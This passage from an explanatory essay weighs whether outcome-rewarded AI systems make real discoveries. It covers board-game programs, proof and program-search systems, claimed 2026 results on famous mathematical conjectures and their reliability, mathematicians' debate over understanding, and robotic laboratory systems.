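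Even a much smaller change can decide whether an agent that acts in the world finds an answer at all, because the agent may run out of attempts if it doesn't find the answer sooner. A computer can make and check 1,800 attempts at colouring a graph, but a laboratory can't cast 1,800 alloys for every idea, and a shop can't try 1,800 pricing strategies.

### What would change each side's mind

A sceptic should ask for a task where guessing doesn't work, the starting model almost never succeeds, and the trained model succeeds regularly without having seen a teacher's solutions. Boxnet comes closest so far. ProRL's lead there was 15 points at both 2,048 and 16,384 attempts, so the starting model had stopped catching up. But the starting model's success rate had already reached 35%, and the trained model still failed about half the puzzles.

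People who think reinforcement learning adds abilities should doubt that view if larger models, longer training and better exploration don't change the pattern. The strongest evidence against it would be that, even on tasks with plenty of room for improvement, the starting model can solve everything the trained model solves if given a few hundred attempts. It would also be evidence against the view if models kept failing to combine skills unless they were first shown examples of how to do it.

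## What outcome-driven systems have discovered

All the problems in the previous section had known answers, but some trained systems have also found things that nobody knew. The earliest clear cases come from board games, where winning is an exact reward and a program can play millions of games against itself.

### Board games

AlphaGo played Move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind had first trained a network to imitate strong human players, then improved it through self-play. DeepMind then used the self-play games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to search ahead through possible moves. It estimated that a human player would have chosen Move 37 about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search rated the positions that followed as promising. Imitation gave AlphaGo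 its starting skill, but this move depended on self-play training and search.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without any human games. It started with random play and the rules of Go, chess or shogi. A search picked each move, and a neural network learned to predict both the search's choice and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. In a match of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Some of what it learned was already known, such as openings that people had played for centuries. But it also sacrificed pieces for long-term activity and advanced its rook's pawns in ways that interested top players.

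Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people could learn from such play. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that might represent chess concepts, and kept those that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that human games didn't already account for. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts and then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on the new puzzles they tried afterward. The study isn't conclusive, because it had only four players and no comparison group, but it suggests that training on wins alone can produce ideas people can use.

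### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

In mathematics, the reward for a correct proof can be almost as exact as the reward for winning a game, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof, using Lean to check its steps. DeepMind trained it further on the successful proofs, which helped it solve harder problems.

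AlphaProof could also train on a problem while trying to solve it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe how a language model wrote easier problems related to the hard one, and AlphaProof practised on them with reinforcement learning. This helps because a model learns little when all its attempts fail. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached the silver-medal standard, although some problems took up to three days. The proofs were new to AlphaProof, but the organisers already had solutions to the problems.

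Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does not update model weights. Like FunSearch, it improves programs by showing a language model some of the best earlier attempts. One of its test problems, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while A = {1, 4} and B = {2, 3} produces no difference more than once.

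For very large n, mathematicians had shown that the largest count could be as low as 0.380927n. AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.380924n. The improvement is tiny, but it was new, and anyone can check it by calculation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's developers contributed to some of its later results by suggesting mathematical techniques for it to try.

### Training on one open problem

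Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own system, TTT-Discover, combines this kind of search with training. It takes OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and trains it on a single unsolved problem, favouring the highest-scoring attempts over a good average. Each attempt can start from an earlier solution, which the system chooses by the score

best reward reached from it + c × rank weight × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n)

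Here T is the number of expansions so far, n is how many times the system has built on this solution or its descendants, and c sets how much the system explores. The rank weight is larger for better solutions. The rule resembles the one in AlphaZero's search but uses the best result from each starting point instead of the average. A run makes 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, or 25,600 in all, and costs about $500.

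| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 untrained attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an Nvidia H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
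| Programming contest on fishing nets (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

TTT-Discover set records on four of these five problems. It tied the record for packing circles into a square, and on another chip-programming task it was no better than the best human programmer. On Erdős's problem, it improved on AlphaEvolve's result by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the best human result. But the untrained model also beat AlphaEvolve when it made 25,600 separate attempts, and those attempts alone account for more than a third of TTT-Discover's gain over AlphaEvolve.

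A set of comparisons on the H100 task shows what search and training each contributed:

| Training | Builds on earlier solutions | Fastest program, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| For the average reward | No | 5,329 |
| For the best reward | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| For the average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| For the best reward | Yes | 1,203 |

Search alone produced most of the speedup, and training alone produced almost none. Search beat the human record only when combined with training that favoured the best attempts. Adding ordinary training for the average reward saved only 75 microseconds more than search alone. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that such training improved a model's average research idea but not its best one. The comparison covers only one problem, though, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between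 repeated runs.

The winning program also ran faster than the human entries on three other types of chip, although its reward came only from runs on the H100. The competition's organisers said its strategy was similar to that of the best human programs but better executed, so the program holds a record but contains little that was new to experts. They also warned that its use of lower-precision numbers could cause problems in real workloads.

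In biology, TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71. An open-source version of AlphaEvolve using the same model reached 0.70 without training. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights.

### Adding a reward for curiosity

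Favouring the best attempts can make a model give up too soon on an approach that starts badly. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward to counter this. While the language model writes a program, a small network predicts how the model's internal state will change with each token. A large prediction error means the token was unusual compared with what the small network has learned to predict. For tokens that weren't the model's top choice, CURIO turns the error into a bonus if it is above average or a penalty if it is below. The weight on this second reward shrinks during training, and the task's score still determines which solutions are good.

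Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with TTT-Discover's method on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, averaging three runs. CURIO did better on five mathematical problems at every size and matched the best reported score on circle packing. Its largest gain was 18%, with the largest model on a problem about Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s. On Erdős's problem, where lower scores are better, the same model averaged 0.380880, slightly worse than TTT-Discover's record of 0.380876.

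Most of the other gains were small. With the 8-billion-parameter model, CURIO improved the average result on Erdős's problem from 0.380995 without curiosity to 0.380932, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported the same figure for their own run with a model of that size. Feng and colleagues don't publish the spread between runs, and for most problems they chose the strength of the curiosity bonus by testing several values on those same problems. The strongest setting did worse than no curiosity on some of them.

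They also report that CURIO's programs were more varied. Their measure compares two programs by their length, their number of lines and the characters they use, so two versions of one idea could count as very different. They acknowledge that neither this measure nor the prediction error shows that the ideas were new.

### The mathematics of 2026

The problems that AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover and CURIO worked on all gave a score for partial progress. In 2026, language models also resolved famous conjectures, for which there is usually no such score:

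| Result | What ran | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved (May) | An internal OpenAI model | Mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved (July) | Claude Fable 5, used by Levent Alpöge | Direct calculation |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force (September) | About 10,000 OpenAI agents for 88 hours | Computer-checked proof |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (November) | Internal Claude models, guided by Alpöge | Computer-checked proof |

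The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. A group of outside mathematicians also checked it.

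OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company says it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a special procedure for searching through proof strategies. It tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and this was one the model solved. The announcement doesn't explain what OpenAI rewarded the model for during training.

The Jacobian conjecture was that if a map moves points by polynomial formulas and changes volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* dates the counterexample to 19 July, when Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented an explicit map in three dimensions. The map's formulas are quick to check, but Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, remarked that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find them.

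The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied a central idea and the agents carried it out. In November, he and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force.

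The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the important zeros of a function called zeta all lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from that line. This implies that the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). If the full hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, ignoring smaller factors.

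Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's report that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude, guided by an expert. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results took a single prompt each. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

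These results are plainly new to the world, but they don't show what outcome rewards contributed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the rewards it used to train the models, and outsiders can't sample the base models to see how often they would have found the same proofs. The models also had years of human mathematics in their pretraining data, a lot of computing time and, in some cases, expert guidance. A sceptic can accept every proof and still argue that reinforcement learning only made the models better at using what they had already learned in pretraining.

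### New proofs from known tools

Mathematicians who study the solutions often recognise the parts. The unit distance proof starts from Erdős's own construction, which uses the Gaussian integers (numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1). The model replaced these with more complicated number systems with more symmetries. Number theorists were familiar with the tools for building such systems, but nobody had expected them to matter for a problem about points in a plane.

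Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman, one of the outside mathematicians, thinks models have an advantage because they can try every known method and can also persist with long, difficult arguments that would overwhelm a person.

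Roman Sauer had a similar experience in October. One of his favourite techniques replaces a geometric object called a manifold with something from a different branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered completely different. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

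A good deal of human mathematics also advances by recombining known methods. The combinations in these proofs were new, and each had to pass a check, so it would be unfair to call the proofs copies. But they don't show whether a model could create the kind of concept that later mathematicians build a field on.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) pointed out in August that models could prove difficult statements, not just disprove general ones by finding a single counterexample. He was referring to ten results that OpenAI had just announced, including one in Ramsey theory that he hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

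The later counts support him. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### How often the models succeed

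Famous successes can make a system seem more reliable than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom write that announcements tend to leave out details such as failed attempts, costs and the amount of human guidance. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and, in its release of 6 October, published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is roughly 6% of the problems posed. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and when the paper was written, nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly. A proof checker can't detect a misstated problem, because it checks only that the proof establishes the statement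 it was given.

OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost of each published result was about 11 times higher. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the proofs. The result on the zeros of the zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure.

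Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test. They chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. The systems had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, so they were harder than a random sample. Even so, solving two open problems within that budget would have been a remarkable achievement a year earlier.

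### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration on the use of AI in mathematics. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that it grew out of a week of discussion among them. They accepted that models could now solve major problems in many fields, but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, the medallists regard solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

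Goodhart's law applies here even though nobody has cheated the reward. A solved problem used to be good evidence of understanding, because a person could rarely solve a famous one without finding an idea that others could use. Mathematicians then spent decades simplifying the idea until students could learn it. A company that optimises for solved problems can get the proof without the rest of this process. The medallists add that companies have rushed out announcements without properly crediting earlier work, and that students may lose the problems they would have learned from.

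The Riemann proof is the most extreme case so far. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed their checks on 21 November, including one by a second, independently written program. Alpöge released no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with the help of several AI models, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still depended on thirteen statements that it didn't prove outright. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but mostly can't yet explain why.

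Mathematicians learned more from the unit distance disproof. In a companion paper, Thomas Bloom asked whether it had improved their understanding of geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes" because it showed that deep number theory was more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected. Part of that understanding came from the people who explained and extended the proof. Some of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample.

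Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs that no one person can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. He thinks interpreting what AI produces may take many mathematicians working together, which he doesn't consider necessarily bad.

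In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's October papers once they understand them, but adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. That might satisfy someone who only wants the next theorem, but it wouldn't answer the medallists' objection. A proof checker gives the same reward to an unreadable proof as to a short one with a useful idea. Developers could reward shorter proofs, or proofs that help another model solve related problems, but these would also be proxies for understanding.

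### Learning from laboratories

Silver and Sutton are most hopeful about science, where experiments can reveal facts that no text contains. Laboratory systems have made useful discoveries, but on a much smaller scale than systems in mathematics.

In 2025, a team at MIT described CRESt, which combines language models with robots that make and test materials. Over three months it tried more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 tests in search of a better fuel-cell catalyst. The best catalyst contained eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The reward was each catalyst's measured performance. A statistical model learned from the results and proposed the next mixtures, while the language models contributed knowledge from published papers. As in AlphaEvolve, the language models' weights stayed fixed.

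OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a similar project in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and an automated laboratory tested them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making one test protein had fallen by 40%. Here too, results guided the search, but the companies did not report training the model on them.

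*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a system that looks for medicines. It proposes biological targets and designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) to act on them, then has robots make the peptides. People run some further tests by hand. The results can change the target the system pursues, the next design and the next test. After five rounds, it had condensed what it learned into a general design rule for peptides. If such a rule also holds for targets that played no part in producing it, it comes closer to an explanation than a single record does.

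Laboratory systems run far fewer trials than computational ones. TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts for about $500, while CRESt, a laboratory system, would need nearly two years to run that many tests at its current pace. Laboratory systems therefore rely more on prior knowledge to choose sensible candidates and are less likely to try something no expert would consider.

Failures are also harder to interpret, and an agent that misidentifies the cause of one will learn the wrong thing from it. If Lean rejects a proof, the proof is wrong or incomplete. Yang and colleagues point out that an unexpected laboratory result might mean the theory is wrong, but could also come from a measurement error, a mistake in the procedure or a factor nobody recorded.

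False successes are a problem too. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is truly better than the record, and a test detects 80% of these but also wrongly passes 5% of the others. Among 25,600 candidates, about 20 good ones and 1,279 bad ones will pass:

| Tests passed in a row | Good candidates left | Bad candidates left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,279 | 2% |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 20% |
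| 3 | 13 | 3 | 80% |

Repeating the test on the candidates that passed takes fairly little work, because most have already dropped out. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent from one test to the next. If the instrument or the analysis is wrong in the same way every time, bad candidates will keep passing.

Something like this may have happened with A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data the system had used to identify its products and concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones, partly because it didn't allow for different atoms sharing the same positions in a crystal.
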